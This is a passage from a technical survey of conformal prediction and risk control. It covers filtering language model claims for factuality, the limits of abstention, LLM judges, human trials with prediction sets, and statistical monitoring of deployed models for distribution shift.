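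The tests used biographies from FActScore, competition problems from MATH and queries from Natural Questions. On the biographies, every rating method kept few true claims when the factuality target was high. A small model trained to check whether a text supports a claim did at least as well as language models asked for their confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computation. On the mathematics problems, the language models' ratings kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty. Giving the language model the reference text when rating claims helped on all three collections. Larger models did not reliably rate claims better. At a 95% target, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters preserved sufficiency as well as one with 32 billion.

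Under Chen and colleagues' definitions, conditional sufficiency can never be lower than sufficiency. Both measures have the same numerator, but conditional sufficiency divides it by the number of originally sufficient answers, which can't exceed the total. Chen and colleagues also reported this pattern as a finding and took it as a sign that filtering largely preserves useful content. The gap between the two measures, which was wider on MATH and Natural Questions, reflects how often the original answers were already insufficient, so the level of conditional sufficiency is better evidence about the filter.

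The factuality guarantee itself failed when the calibration data did not match deployment. Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on 50 labelled examples of GPT-4's output, then applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. Factuality fell below the target, especially at high targets and most of all on MATH. With some of the support-checking models, the filter stayed on target but kept few true claims, and these models did worse when Llama-3.2-3B wrote the answers. The difference in labelling may explain part of the failure, since people labelled the GPT-4 examples and gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled the test answers.

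Plausible falsehoods did more damage. Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones that gpt-5-nano had written to resemble a model's own mistakes. Factuality fell sharply as the share rose, and on MATH it fell quickly even at 10%. Calibrating on answers with the same share of planted falsehoods restored factuality to the target but left many more answers empty, which the factuality measure does not show.

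### Keeping more of the answer

A better method of rating claims lets the filter keep more of them at the same target. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) trained a combination of four ratings to keep as many claims as possible. On medical questions with a 90% target, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

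The method also lets the target probability of an error-free answer vary with the question. For each question, it picks a level that should keep at least 70% of the claims and reports that level to the user. When the target was 90%, the filter deleted nearly all of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine, but at 63% almost the whole answer survived. The reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the measured frequencies well. A user may reasonably decide that a 63% chance of an error-free answer is too low for medical advice, but that figure applies to an answer that still has most of its content.

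Deleting claims can also do harm that the loss does not count. The shingles answer recommends the vaccine for adults aged 50 and older and explains that it takes two doses. If a filter kept the recommendation and deleted the sentence about doses, the loss would be 0, yet a reader might never get the second dose.

A loss designed for the task can count omissions. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses a different loss for each kind of task. When a model has to extract names from a text, for example, the loss rises for both wrong and missed names, so the model can no longer avoid errors by returning an empty list. But the system can still abstain from the whole text, and the risk covers only the texts it accepts.

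Kotte calculates how much abstention is unavoidable. Let μ be the model's average loss when it answers everything, and suppose each loss is at most 1. If the system answers a fraction p of inputs with an average loss of at most α, then μ can be no larger than αp + (1−p). The abstention rate, 1−p, must therefore be at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α).

For a 10% limit, a 72-billion-parameter model with an average loss of 0.24 on name extraction must abstain on at least 15.6% of texts. A 3-billion-parameter model with an average loss of 0.42 must abstain on at least 35.6%. On a version of Natural Questions where five models had an average loss of 0.80, the minimum was 78%. A developer can estimate the average loss, μ, from labelled cases before calibrating, and this can show that a target would leave most users without an answer. The true abstention rate will usually be higher than the minimum, which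 assumes that the system abstains on its worst outputs.

### When another model supplies the labels

Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem works with any judge of whether a claim is true, including an automatic one. The guarantee then concerns that judge's verdicts. To extend it to the truth, the developer has to add the judge's error:

P(the answer contains a false claim) ≤ P(the judge rejects a claim in it) + P(the judge accepts every claim, but at least one is false).

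If the filter keeps the first probability to 5% and the second is 4%, the union bound limits the chance of a false claim to at most 9%, even if the two kinds of error are related. The second probability applies to a whole answer, so it grows with the number of claims. If each of ten claims has a 2% chance of being a falsehood that the judge accepts, the second probability could be as high as 20%.

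In Chen and colleagues' study, gpt-5-nano supplied the labels. On 200 biographical claims, it agreed with two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with each other (73.0%). But disagreement on nearly a quarter of claims is large compared with a 5% error budget, and the agreement rate alone does not measure how often the model accepts false claims.

In both papers by Rehman and Yeh, the model that wrote the answers also judged them, so it may have accepted its own misconceptions. In the GPT-4o-mini experiments, the judge had a reference answer and the retrieved evidence, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

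Human labels can be used to bound the judge's error. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) uses a calibration set of human preferences to decide when to accept a model judge's verdict, with a high-probability bound on how often accepted verdicts disagree with people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) bounds the rate of wrong verdicts in a similar way. When the judge is uncertain, it searches the web for evidence, and passes the case to a person if it is still uncertain.

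These bounds are averages over the cases the judge decides, but a claim filter keeps the claims that look most reliable. The judge may be wrong more often about the false claims that pass the filter than about claims in general. The human labels may be wrong too. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), whose guarantees are also for agreement with people, cautions against reading them as "absolute correctness certificates".

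### Rare disasters and frequent small errors

A limit on average loss does not distinguish between a program that misses 1% of the pixels in every polyp and one that outlines 99 polyps perfectly but misses the hundredth completely. Both have an average loss, or risk, of 0.01. The first program's errors are probably harmless, but the second leaves one patient in a hundred with an undetected polyp.

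The developer can give severe errors more weight, as in the earlier brain-scan example, where a missed stroke had a loss of 100, but this requires more data. In conformal risk control, if B is the largest possible loss and n is the number of calibration examples, B/(n+1) counts toward the risk limit α even when the calibration set contains no errors, so n must be at least B/α − 1. If a completely missed polyp has a loss of 100 instead of 1 and the limit stays at 0.10, the minimum rises from nine examples to 999. Even with well-chosen weights, fewer small errors can offset an additional severe one in the average loss.

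A developer can instead limit how often the loss exceeds a chosen level, as Cherian and colleagues do for language models. For the polyps, this could mean limiting the share of images in which the program misses more than half of the polyp. That share is zero for the first program and 1% for the second. Even if the program never misses more than half of a polyp during calibration, a developer who tests a single threshold fixed in advance needs at least 230 calibration images to certify a limit of 1% with 90% confidence.

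This guarantee controls how often bad cases occur, but not how bad they are, since missing 51% of a polyp counts the same as missing all of it. Cherian and colleagues' method also requires that an empty answer have zero loss and that deleting a claim never raise the loss. The loss therefore can't penalise an answer for leaving out the second vaccine dose.

### A small error rate over many steps

Suppose a software agent has an independent 1% chance of error at each step. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A guarantee of at most 1% error per step can be accurate and still mislead a user who needs the whole task to succeed.

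Errors in real tasks are seldom independent, so a per-step guarantee doesn't determine the chance that a run contains an error. At an error rate of 1% per step, a 100-step run averages one error. The chance that a run contains any error could be as low as 1%, if the errors all occur in the same few runs, or as high as 100%, if no run contains more than one.

The developer can divide the error budget among the steps. For a 5% limit on a run of 100 steps, each step gets 0.05%, and the union bound covers the whole run whether or not the errors are independent. But a conformal threshold at that level needs at least 1,999 calibration examples to be finite, and it may reject nearly everything. Rehman and Yeh mention MiCP, a method that divides an error budget among the turns of a model's reasoning and also decides when to stop.

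Treating a whole run as one calibration example avoids the division, as Cheung and colleagues did for step-by-step solutions. The loss is then 1 if the run contains any error. This approach requires labels for complete runs. A guarantee calibrated on runs of 20 steps also does not extend to runs of 100 steps.

### Intervals that are valid but too wide to use

Intervals for numerical predictions can also be uninformative. The simplest conformal method puts the same margin on both sides of every prediction. Suppose half of all cases are easy, with errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, and half are hard, with errors spread evenly between −4 and 4. A margin of 3.2 covers all the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones, for 90% overall. But a margin of 0.9 would cover 90% of the easy cases, so their intervals are more than three times as wide as that level of coverage requires.

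Cotton (2026), in *Marginally Useful*, measures what this pooling of errors costs when a user wants a full forecast, with a probability for every possible outcome. A standard measure of such a forecast is the log score, the logarithm of the probability density that it gave to the actual outcome. Let R be the model's error and X the input. With plenty of calibration data, a forecast that uses one pooled error distribution for every input has an average log score below the best possible one by exactly

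I(R; X),

the mutual information between the error and the input. This is zero only if the input reveals nothing about the likely size or direction of the error. More calibration data cannot reduce it.

The loss in the example is 0.38 in natural-log units. Cotton interprets such losses in terms of betting. If a bookmaker set fair odds from the pooled forecast, a gambler who knew which cases were easy could multiply their money by about e^0.38, or 1.46, per round in the long run.

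As Cotton's paper explains, this loss comes from using the same error distribution for every input, so its conclusion goes too far in treating the loss as a necessary consequence of the coverage guarantee. A developer can instead divide each error by an estimate of its typical size for that input, then calibrate as usual. If the estimates are right, the margins in the example become 0.9 for easy cases and 3.6 for hard ones, and both groups have 90% coverage. The overall guarantee holds even if the estimates are poor, but the intervals may again be too wide or too narrow for particular cases.

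Many users don't need a full forecast. Cotton accepts that conformal methods are often ideal when coverage is the goal, as in shortlisting. *Conformal Prediction == Bayes?* (2025) advises keeping the full forecast when later steps update it with new information or use it to choose actions, and adding the conformal set only at the end.

For classifiers, the average size of the prediction sets is a simple measure of usefulness to report beside coverage. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) justifies this measure theoretically by relating the reduction in set size to the information gained about the answer. Comparing set sizes is fair only when coverage has stayed on target. In the temperature experiments on MMLU-Pro, for example, the sets shrank because they were losing correct answers.

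## How people read the guarantees

The pathologist in the opening example wanted to read 90% as the chance that one patient's set is right. Surveys and experiments can test whether people do this and whether it makes their decisions worse. These are separate questions because a doctor may misstate a guarantee without relying on it too much, and a doctor who does rely on it too much may still make better decisions than one with no help.

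### The precedent of confidence intervals

People can misread confidence intervals the same way they misread prediction sets. Neyman's 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true value if the procedure were repeated over many samples, not the probability that the one interval a researcher has computed contains it.

Suppose a scale gives readings up to half a gram above or below the true weight, with every error in that range equally likely. A chemist weighs a sample twice and reports the interval between the two readings. This is a 50% confidence interval, because half the time one reading is too high and the other too low, so the true weight lies between them. But if the readings are 0.6 grams apart, they can't both be on the same side of the true weight, so the interval must contain it. If they are 0.1 grams apart, only about 11% of such intervals contain it.

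*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares misreadings of conformal coverage to the older misreading of confidence intervals, citing a 2014 survey by Rink Hoekstra and colleagues. In that survey, 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology judged six statements about a 95% confidence interval. All six were false, yet both groups endorsed more than three on average.

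Miguel García-Pérez and Rocío Alcalá-Quintana disputed this reading in 2016. They argued that some of the six statements are acceptable under one of the two established interpretations of an interval, and that the questionnaire forced people to answer even when they didn't know. Their version added two correct statements, and master's students clearly preferred these once the analysis excluded answers they would rather have skipped. So the survey may overstate how many people hold a firm false belief. It also tested what people say about an interval rather than how they use one.

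### Misstatements in medical papers

Jessica Hullman's list of misconceptions in medical papers includes the same error about conformal prediction. One example is a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that describes the method as a tool "that can produce personalized measures of uncertainty". The program computes each prediction set from the patient's own data, which probably explains the confusion, but the 90% is still an average across patients.

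Specialists make this mistake too. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a 95% prediction set containing diseases B and D, and says that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability".

A paper can misstate the guarantee and still give good advice. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* presents the guarantee as confidence for the individual patient. But it takes an ambiguous set to mean that the biomarkers are inconclusive, and recommends closer monitoring or further tests rather than a change in treatment, which is sensible whatever the 90% means. When a reader asked whether it was a misconception to say that a case cannot be classified at 90% confidence, Hullman thought the wording was fine as long as nobody took the 90% as the probability for that case.

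People also wrongly assume that the score detects unfamiliar inputs. The score compares a candidate answer with the model's prediction, and a model can assign a high probability to an answer even when the input is unlike anything in its training data. If someone gave the tissue classifier a photograph of a carpet, its nine probabilities would still add up to 1. It might give stroma a probability of 0.97, for a score of only 0.03, and return a set containing only stroma. The sepsis model COMPOSER uses a separate component to reject unfamiliar cases.

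Some papers also describe methods that tolerate distribution shift as if the developer didn't need to know anything about the shift. Even the method by Gibbs and colleagues, which Hullman considers the least demanding, requires the developer to choose a class of shifts in advance. If the developer allows only for changes in patients' ages, for example, the guarantee doesn't cover a change of scanner.

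Sceptical papers sometimes understate the guarantees by describing every conformal method as offering only a marginal one. That may be true of the simplest version, but not of versions with a separate threshold for each class.

Hullman and colleagues say that applied papers "occasionally" misread coverage as individualised, but give no count. The examples show that authors misstate the guarantee, but give little evidence about the people who use the sets. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) ran one of the largest experiments with such users, reported in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, and still say it is unclear whether people misread the coverage rate or disregard answers outside the set.

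### What the guarantee leaves undecided

A doctor who reads the guarantee correctly still has to choose an action. The usual rule in decision theory is to pick the action with the lowest expected loss, which requires a probability for each diagnosis. Hullman and colleagues point out that a prediction set doesn't show which of its members are more likely, and describe several ways a user might make up for the missing information.

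In their example, three conditions A, B and C have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a set with 95% coverage contains B and C. Suppose the doctor must treat for B or for C. Treating for B when the patient has C has a loss of 6, the reverse mistake has a loss of 4, and both treatments are equally bad for a patient with A. The right choice depends on how the doctor uses the set:

- One doctor divides the 95% between B and C according to their prior probabilities, which gives 63% and 32%. Leaving out A, the expected loss is 1.9 for treating B and 2.5 for treating C, so this doctor treats for B.
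- Another treats both listed conditions as equally likely. The expected losses are then 3 and 2, and the doctor treats for C.
- A cautious doctor compares the worst losses within the set, 6 and 4, and also treats for C.
- A doctor with good records looks up how often each condition was correct when the program returned this same set. The answer could favour either treatment.

The doctor who divides the 95% also gives A a 5% probability, which assumes that average coverage applies to this set. Records of cases with the same set might show that A was correct in 30% of them, even though overall coverage was exactly 95%. A doctor who had those records would not need the coverage figure.

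Hullman and colleagues cite work by Kiyani and colleagues (2025) showing that the cautious rule is optimal for a certain kind of risk-averse user who knows only the prediction set and its coverage. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* instead derives the decision rule that minimises expected loss under the worst population consistent with the coverage guarantee, and the prediction sets that suit that rule. Users can therefore get a recommended action from the theory only after they have chosen what to protect against.

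A doctor may also have information that isn't in the model's inputs, such as how the patient looked during the examination. Even a perfectly calibrated probability based on those inputs could then be wrong given what the doctor knows.

The usefulness of a prediction set also depends on the user's skill. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who always recognises the right answer if the set contains it, and a guesser who picks from the set at random. If every set has ten answers and coverage is 95%, the expert is right 95% of the time and the guesser 9.5%. With two answers per set and 80% coverage, the expert is right 80% of the time and the guesser 40%.

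### Trials of people's accuracy

The clearest evidence that real people can benefit from conformal sets comes from the preregistered trial that a reader described to Hullman in the exchange about Recht's objection. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and one of three conditions: no help, the model's top three answers, or a conformal set. The top-three lists and the conformal sets had about the same coverage, and participants knew what it was.

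The gain in the table is the difference in average accuracy between conformal sets and fixed lists, measured in standard deviations of participants' scores. The last two columns give the share of answers that people chose from the list or set they saw.

| Task | Stated coverage | Average conformal set size | Gain over fixed lists | Answers from fixed list | Answers from conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
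| Objects in photographs | 94% | 1.68 | 0.5 | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions in online comments | 92% | 2.49 | 0.4 | 94% | 92% |
| Types of named entity | 98% | 1.82 | 0.7 | 99% | 99% |

All three gains were statistically significant, and so were the larger gains over working without help. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. The trial can't show whether conformal sets did better because they are smaller on average or because their size signals which cases are hard. In a follow-up, increasing the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 emotions lowered accuracy to 56.9%, so set size evidently affects accuracy.

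On two of the three tasks, however, the model's top answer was more accurate than people with any kind of help. On the emotion task, it was right 67.2% of the time. Sets improved people's decisions on that task, but using the model's top answer would have improved accuracy more.

Zhang and colleagues found a smaller advantage for sets, and only on unfamiliar images. They had 600 people each label 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories. Four photographs were ordinary, and the other 12 had severe blur, frost or similar corruption. Participants saw either the model's top answer, its top ten answers, a conformal set with a 95% target or no predictions. The single answers and the lists of ten included the model's probabilities, but the sets did not.

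| Help | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Top answer | 74% | 59% |
| Top ten answers | 76% | 59% |
| Conformal set | 73% | 63% |
| Model alone | 73% | 52% |

The sets averaged about 20 labels for ordinary images and 39 for corrupted ones. On hard ordinary images, people were right 74% of the time when the sets averaged eight labels, but only 53% when they averaged more than 50. The images with larger sets were also harder, so set size may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy.

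Corrupting the images should have broken the guarantee, but for the images in the experiment, the prediction sets still contained the correct label 95% of the time. Across all the images that Zhang and colleagues corrupted, coverage ranged from 72% to 91%, depending on the type of corruption. Hullman, a co-author, wrote in a later blog post that ideally they would have tested cases where the stated guarantee was false. The results therefore don't show how people respond when the stated coverage is 95% but the actual coverage is 70%.

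Both experiments used members of the public and counted every error equally. Hullman and colleagues criticise accuracy as a measure of decisions because it ignores how serious each mistake is. A doctor who refers a patient for a possible melanoma may be making the right decision even if psoriasis is more likely. There is less evidence from professionals. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) cites a study in which physicians and nurses using a Google tool for skin conditions improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases.

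### Relying on sets too much or too little

In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people given sets with a stated coverage of 92% chose answers outside them about as often as that coverage implied they should, so they were not treating it as certainty. People given fixed lists stayed within them slightly too often.

This match is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people answered outside the set when the set was wrong. On the emotion task, people answered outside the set 8% of the time, and the sets omitted the correct answer about 8% of the time. Those could all be the same cases, but if people went outside the set at random, the two would coincide in only about 0.6% of cases. Participants also saw the correct answer after every response, which let them learn how reliable the sets were, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right.

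Another large experiment suggests that people may rely on prediction sets too little. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collected about 194,000 answers from 2,751 people who were classifying images. One version of the system required them to choose from the prediction set, while another encouraged this but allowed other answers. People were more accurate when they had to choose from the set, so their own judgement about when to leave it was lowering their accuracy.

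Forcing a person to choose from the set can cause what Straitouri and colleagues call counterfactual harm, where the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 70 of 100 cases. The sets omit the correct diagnosis in ten cases, including six that the doctor would have got right. With the sets, the doctor is right in 80 cases, but those six patients are now misdiagnosed.

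That count assumes that shortening a set never turns a right answer into a wrong one, as long as the set still contains the truth. Nobody can verify this for individual decisions, because it compares what a person did with what the same person would have done with a different set. A weaker assumption, that shorter sets help on average, can be tested by experiment but gives only a range for the harm. In the example, the range based on the doctor's unaided answers alone is 6% to 32% of cases. The doctor's results with the sets narrow it to between 6% and 16%, because only ten of the 20 remaining errors occur where the set contains the truth, and at most those ten could be further correct answers lost. Straitouri and colleagues used conformal risk control to keep the harm below a chosen limit, and found that a stricter limit can lower accuracy.

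Other evidence shows people following a model too readily, but only when its answers came without a coverage guarantee. On the hardest corrupted images in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people with no help were right 52% of the time. Those who saw the model's top ten answers were right only 30% of the time, because the list contained the correct answer for just 20% of these images. Those who saw conformal sets, which contained the correct answer for 90% of the images, were right 51% of the time.

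*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a news article on a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model made radiologists more likely to follow incorrect suggestions, while step-by-step reasoning gave the best results. Conformal sets may carry the same risk because they look much like the lists doctors already use.

Information about uncertainty can also raise trust. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports a test in which nine physicians reviewed a program's outlines of diseased tissue. When they saw the program's uncertainty, their average trust score rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. They may have concentrated on the doubtful areas or checked less carefully, and trust scores and review times can't show which.

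No one has yet tested the fear that a coverage guarantee itself makes people rely too much on a model. Researchers could test this directly by showing people identical prediction sets with different stated guarantees, including false ones, and comparing how often they accepted a set that did not contain the correct answer.

### Sets that help some groups more than others

Help that improves people's average performance can still make them do worse in some cases. In Cresswell and colleagues' object-recognition task, people who saw conformal sets tended to do worse than unaided people on classes that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries.

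In a second preregistered trial, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, 2024) tested whether equal coverage would make the benefits fairer. They recruited 600 people for three tasks and compared ordinary conformal sets with sets that used a separate threshold for each group. They measured each group's benefit by its odds ratio, the odds of a correct answer with sets divided by the odds without them. The table's benefit ratio is the largest odds ratio among the groups divided by the smallest, so 1 means every group benefited equally.

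| Task and groups | Coverage gap, one threshold | Coverage gap, separate thresholds | Set-size gap, one threshold | Set-size gap, separate thresholds | Benefit ratio, one threshold | Benefit ratio, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from photograph, by age | 11.4 points | 2.6 points | 0.75 | 3.16 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from biography, by gender | 2.7 points | 0.0 points | 0.03 | 0.43 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
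| Emotion from voice, by gender | 3.9 points | 0.6 points | 0.07 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Separate thresholds made coverage more equal but the benefits less equal in all three tasks. Raising coverage for a group on which the model performs poorly requires adding answers to that group's sets, and longer sets are harder to use. For photographs of older people, the odds ratio fell from 1.08 to 0.91, which would mean that the sets made people less accurate than they were with no help. That estimate was not statistically significant, because few of the photographs showed older people.

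This complicates the earlier case for separate thresholds. They correct coverage within each group, which someone who acts automatically on the sets may need. But when a person makes the final choice, correcting coverage can widen the gap in outcomes between groups.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set sizes instead, and *Beyond Procedure* (2026) develops that idea with a theoretical argument that grouping similar labels during calibration narrows the differences in size. But in the trial, a non-conformal method gave biographies of women and men sets of almost identical average size and still had a benefit ratio of 1.34, about as unequal as the result with separate thresholds. A developer who wants every group to benefit equally therefore has to measure the accuracy of people's decisions in each group, because neither coverage nor set size is a reliable substitute.

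## Checking and stating a guarantee after deployment

Once its tissue program is in use, a hospital can check the guarantee directly. It can draw live patches at random, ask a pathologist to label them without seeing the program's output, and count how often the prediction sets omit the right tissue type. A tuned threshold, an unlucky calibration set, a new scanner or a compressed model can each push the miss rate above the allowed level, and this audit measures that rate whatever the cause. The audit can't show whether the loss was well chosen, because it measures the same loss as the guarantee.

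### What 200 labelled cases can show

Suppose the error budget is 10% and the audit finds 30 misses in 200 patches. If the true miss rate were 10%, the probability of 30 or more misses would be

Σ (200 choose j) · 0.1ʲ · 0.9²⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j from 30 to 200,

which is 1.6%. That is strong evidence of a breach but says much less about its size, since the exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from just over 10% to about 21%.

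The audit often fails to detect smaller breaches. A test at the 5% level needs at least 28 misses to signal a breach. The audit finds that many about 68% of the time if the true miss rate is 15%, but only about 22% of the time if it is 12%.

A group that makes up 5% of patients supplies only about 10 of the 200 patches. At the same 5% significance level, the hospital would need four misses among those 10 to conclude that the group's miss rate exceeds the budget. If the true miss rate were 30%, three times the budget, the audit would find four or more misses only 35% of the time. Getting 200 patches from this group by random sampling would take about 4,000 labels. Sampling the group separately takes fewer labels, provided the hospital can identify the group's patients before labelling their patches.

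Checking a strict error budget takes many labeled cases, even if the system makes no errors. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%, a developer needs 299 cases without an error, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. If the plan allows for one error, it needs 473 cases. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 299 cases without an error only 22% of the time. The developer has to choose the plan in advance, because extending the sample after an error gives the system a second chance to pass.

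### Testing again and again

Repeated audits, by contrast, raise too many false alarms. If 28 or more misses in a sample of 200 triggers an alarm, a program with a true miss rate of exactly 10% will trigger one about 4.3% of the time. With a fresh sample every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 41%.

The hospital could divide its 5% over all future audits, as Bonferroni's correction does over thresholds, but the later audits would then have almost nothing left. Under the better of two schemes that Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, consider, the twelfth audit would get a level of about 0.02%. They propose a sequential test instead:

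1. From labelled cases collected before deployment, compute an upper bound on the original risk that fails with probability at most δ/2.
2. After each new labelled case, update a lower bound on the live risk. The chance that this bound is ever above the true risk, at any point in the sequence, is at most δ/2.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

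The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most δ, no matter how often the hospital checks. A hospital with a fixed limit of 10% can skip the first step and raise the alarm when the lower bound exceeds that limit.

The tolerance lets the test ignore harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas applied the test to prediction sets for small photographs, with a 10% limit on misses and a tolerance of five percentage points. Of the three levels of fog they added, only the heaviest consistently did more harm than the tolerance allows. With handwritten digits, moving the digit within the image hurt the classifier most, although to a person it looks like the mildest change, which suggests that inspecting images by eye is a poor substitute for counting errors.

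The test assumes independent cases but allows the population to drift. Under drift, it tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so it responds slowly to a late change. Suppose the miss rate is 8% for the first 9,000 labelled cases and then jumps to 20%. The average passes 10% only after another 1,800 cases, and the test needs still more to allow for chance. Starting a new test at every case prevents earlier cases from slowing the response, but it weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ cases before the first false alarm, so δ has to be far smaller than 0.10.

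### Betting against exchangeability

Conformal scores can also be used to test exchangeability itself. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses this test to decide when a model needs retraining, and *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains the test, called a conformal test martingale, as a series of bets. Each new labelled case gets a p-value, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high as its own. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no betting strategy makes money on them on average.

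An imaginary gambler starts with one unit and bets that the p-values will be low. A simple bet multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45 and a p-value of 0.90 by 0.60. If exchangeability holds, the probability that the money ever reaches c units is at most 1/c. An alarm set at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely. Nine p-values of 0.05 in a row would trigger it.

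This test can raise an alarm over harmless changes. For example, a sepsis model might start to receive data from more young patients, whose risk is lower and easier to predict. Prinster and colleagues reweight the cases to adapt to such mild changes, and their system raises an alarm only when the reweighting no longer fits. A second test that looks only at the inputs helps find the cause. If only the main test raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and answers has probably changed. Earlier versions of their paper left out an assumption that the theory needs, but they have since added it.

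### Labels that arrive late or only for some cases

All these tests need the true answers, or labels. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) distinguishes delays from selection. If every label arrives late and the delay doesn't depend on the case, the measured error rate is only out of date. If the model's own decisions determine who gets a label, the measured rate can be wrong however long the hospital waits. The measured rate can also be wrong when the delay depends on the answer, as when a bank learns of some frauds within days but can treat a payment as legitimate only after months without a complaint.

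A small random audit fixes much of the selection problem. In the earlier example, 90 of the 100 misses were among the 600 patches that the program filed without review. If the hospital labels a random tenth of those 600, it should find about nine misses in 60 patches. Adding these to the ten misses among the 400 reviewed patches gives 19 misses in 460, or 4%, which is far too low because each audited patch represents ten. Counting each audited patch ten times gives the correct estimate of 90 + 10 misses in 1,000, or 10%.

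Prati and de Faria correct the model's probabilities using the labels that have arrived, then fill in the missing labels with the corrected probabilities. On real data, this recovered some performance measures and only partly corrected others. If nobody ever labels the cases the model rejects, the correction can't be checked on those cases either.

Rare classes make the wait longer. Suppose a class makes up 1% of cases, the hospital labels a random tenth of all cases, and each label arrives 500 cases late. The hospital then has to look back over about 3,500 cases for a 95% chance of having even one labelled example, according to Prati and de Faria's formula. Outbreaks and other clusters can make the wait much longer. In one simulation, two classes each made up about 8% of cases but arrived in bursts, and 58% of 60-case windows contained no example of a given class. If the cases had arrived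 independently, fewer than 1% of windows would have lacked one.

Some outcomes are never observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy* is about predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes are observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) notes that these decisions depend on the same judgements the model is meant to support, and perhaps on bedside factors that nobody recorded. If doctors withdraw treatment because they expect no recovery, no audit can establish whether the patient would have recovered.

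### Doing with fewer labels, or none

Monitoring without labels is unreliable. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated mental-health service in which the share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%. None of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal, and some raised occasional alerts before anything had changed. A monitor with immediate labels raised an alarm soon after the decline began. When the labels arrived a month late, it raised no alarm during the simulation, though the delay took up 18 of the 20 steps.

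In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the deployed model's errors. The estimates need only separate large errors from small ones, which is easier than predicting the size of each error. But a shift in the data may affect the second model too, and without live labels it is hard to tell whether an alarm is reliable.

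A more dependable option combines a few true labels with many machine-made ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk from the machine labels and corrects it with the true ones. Suppose the machine labels imply a miss rate of 7% on a large unlabelled sample. On a random labelled sample, they imply 6% when the true rate is 10%. The corrected estimate is 7% + (10% − 6%) = 11%. This estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the machine labels are, and accurate ones make it less variable.

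The gain was modest. In an image test with one true label and 15 unlabelled images per step, the risk passed its limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the version using only true labels at about step 800, while a label-free method never raised one. The system therefore ran over its limit for about 160 steps before even the fastest monitor raised an alarm, although the settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm.

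### Measuring where the data are thin

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) proposes a measure of how often cases in deployment are of a kind with few examples in the data. The developer divides all possible cases into states, such as combinations of tissue type, scanner and age band, and chooses a minimum number of examples per state, τ. The blind-spot mass is the probability that a new case belongs to a state with fewer than τ examples in the data.

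For τ = 1, a classical method, Good–Turing estimation, estimates the answer by dividing the number of states seen exactly once by the number of examples. If 1,000 calibration patches include 80 combinations that occur only once, about 8% of new patches should belong to combinations that don't appear in the data. This is because a patch picked at random from the 1,000 has an 80 in 1,000 chance of having a combination that none of the other patches has.

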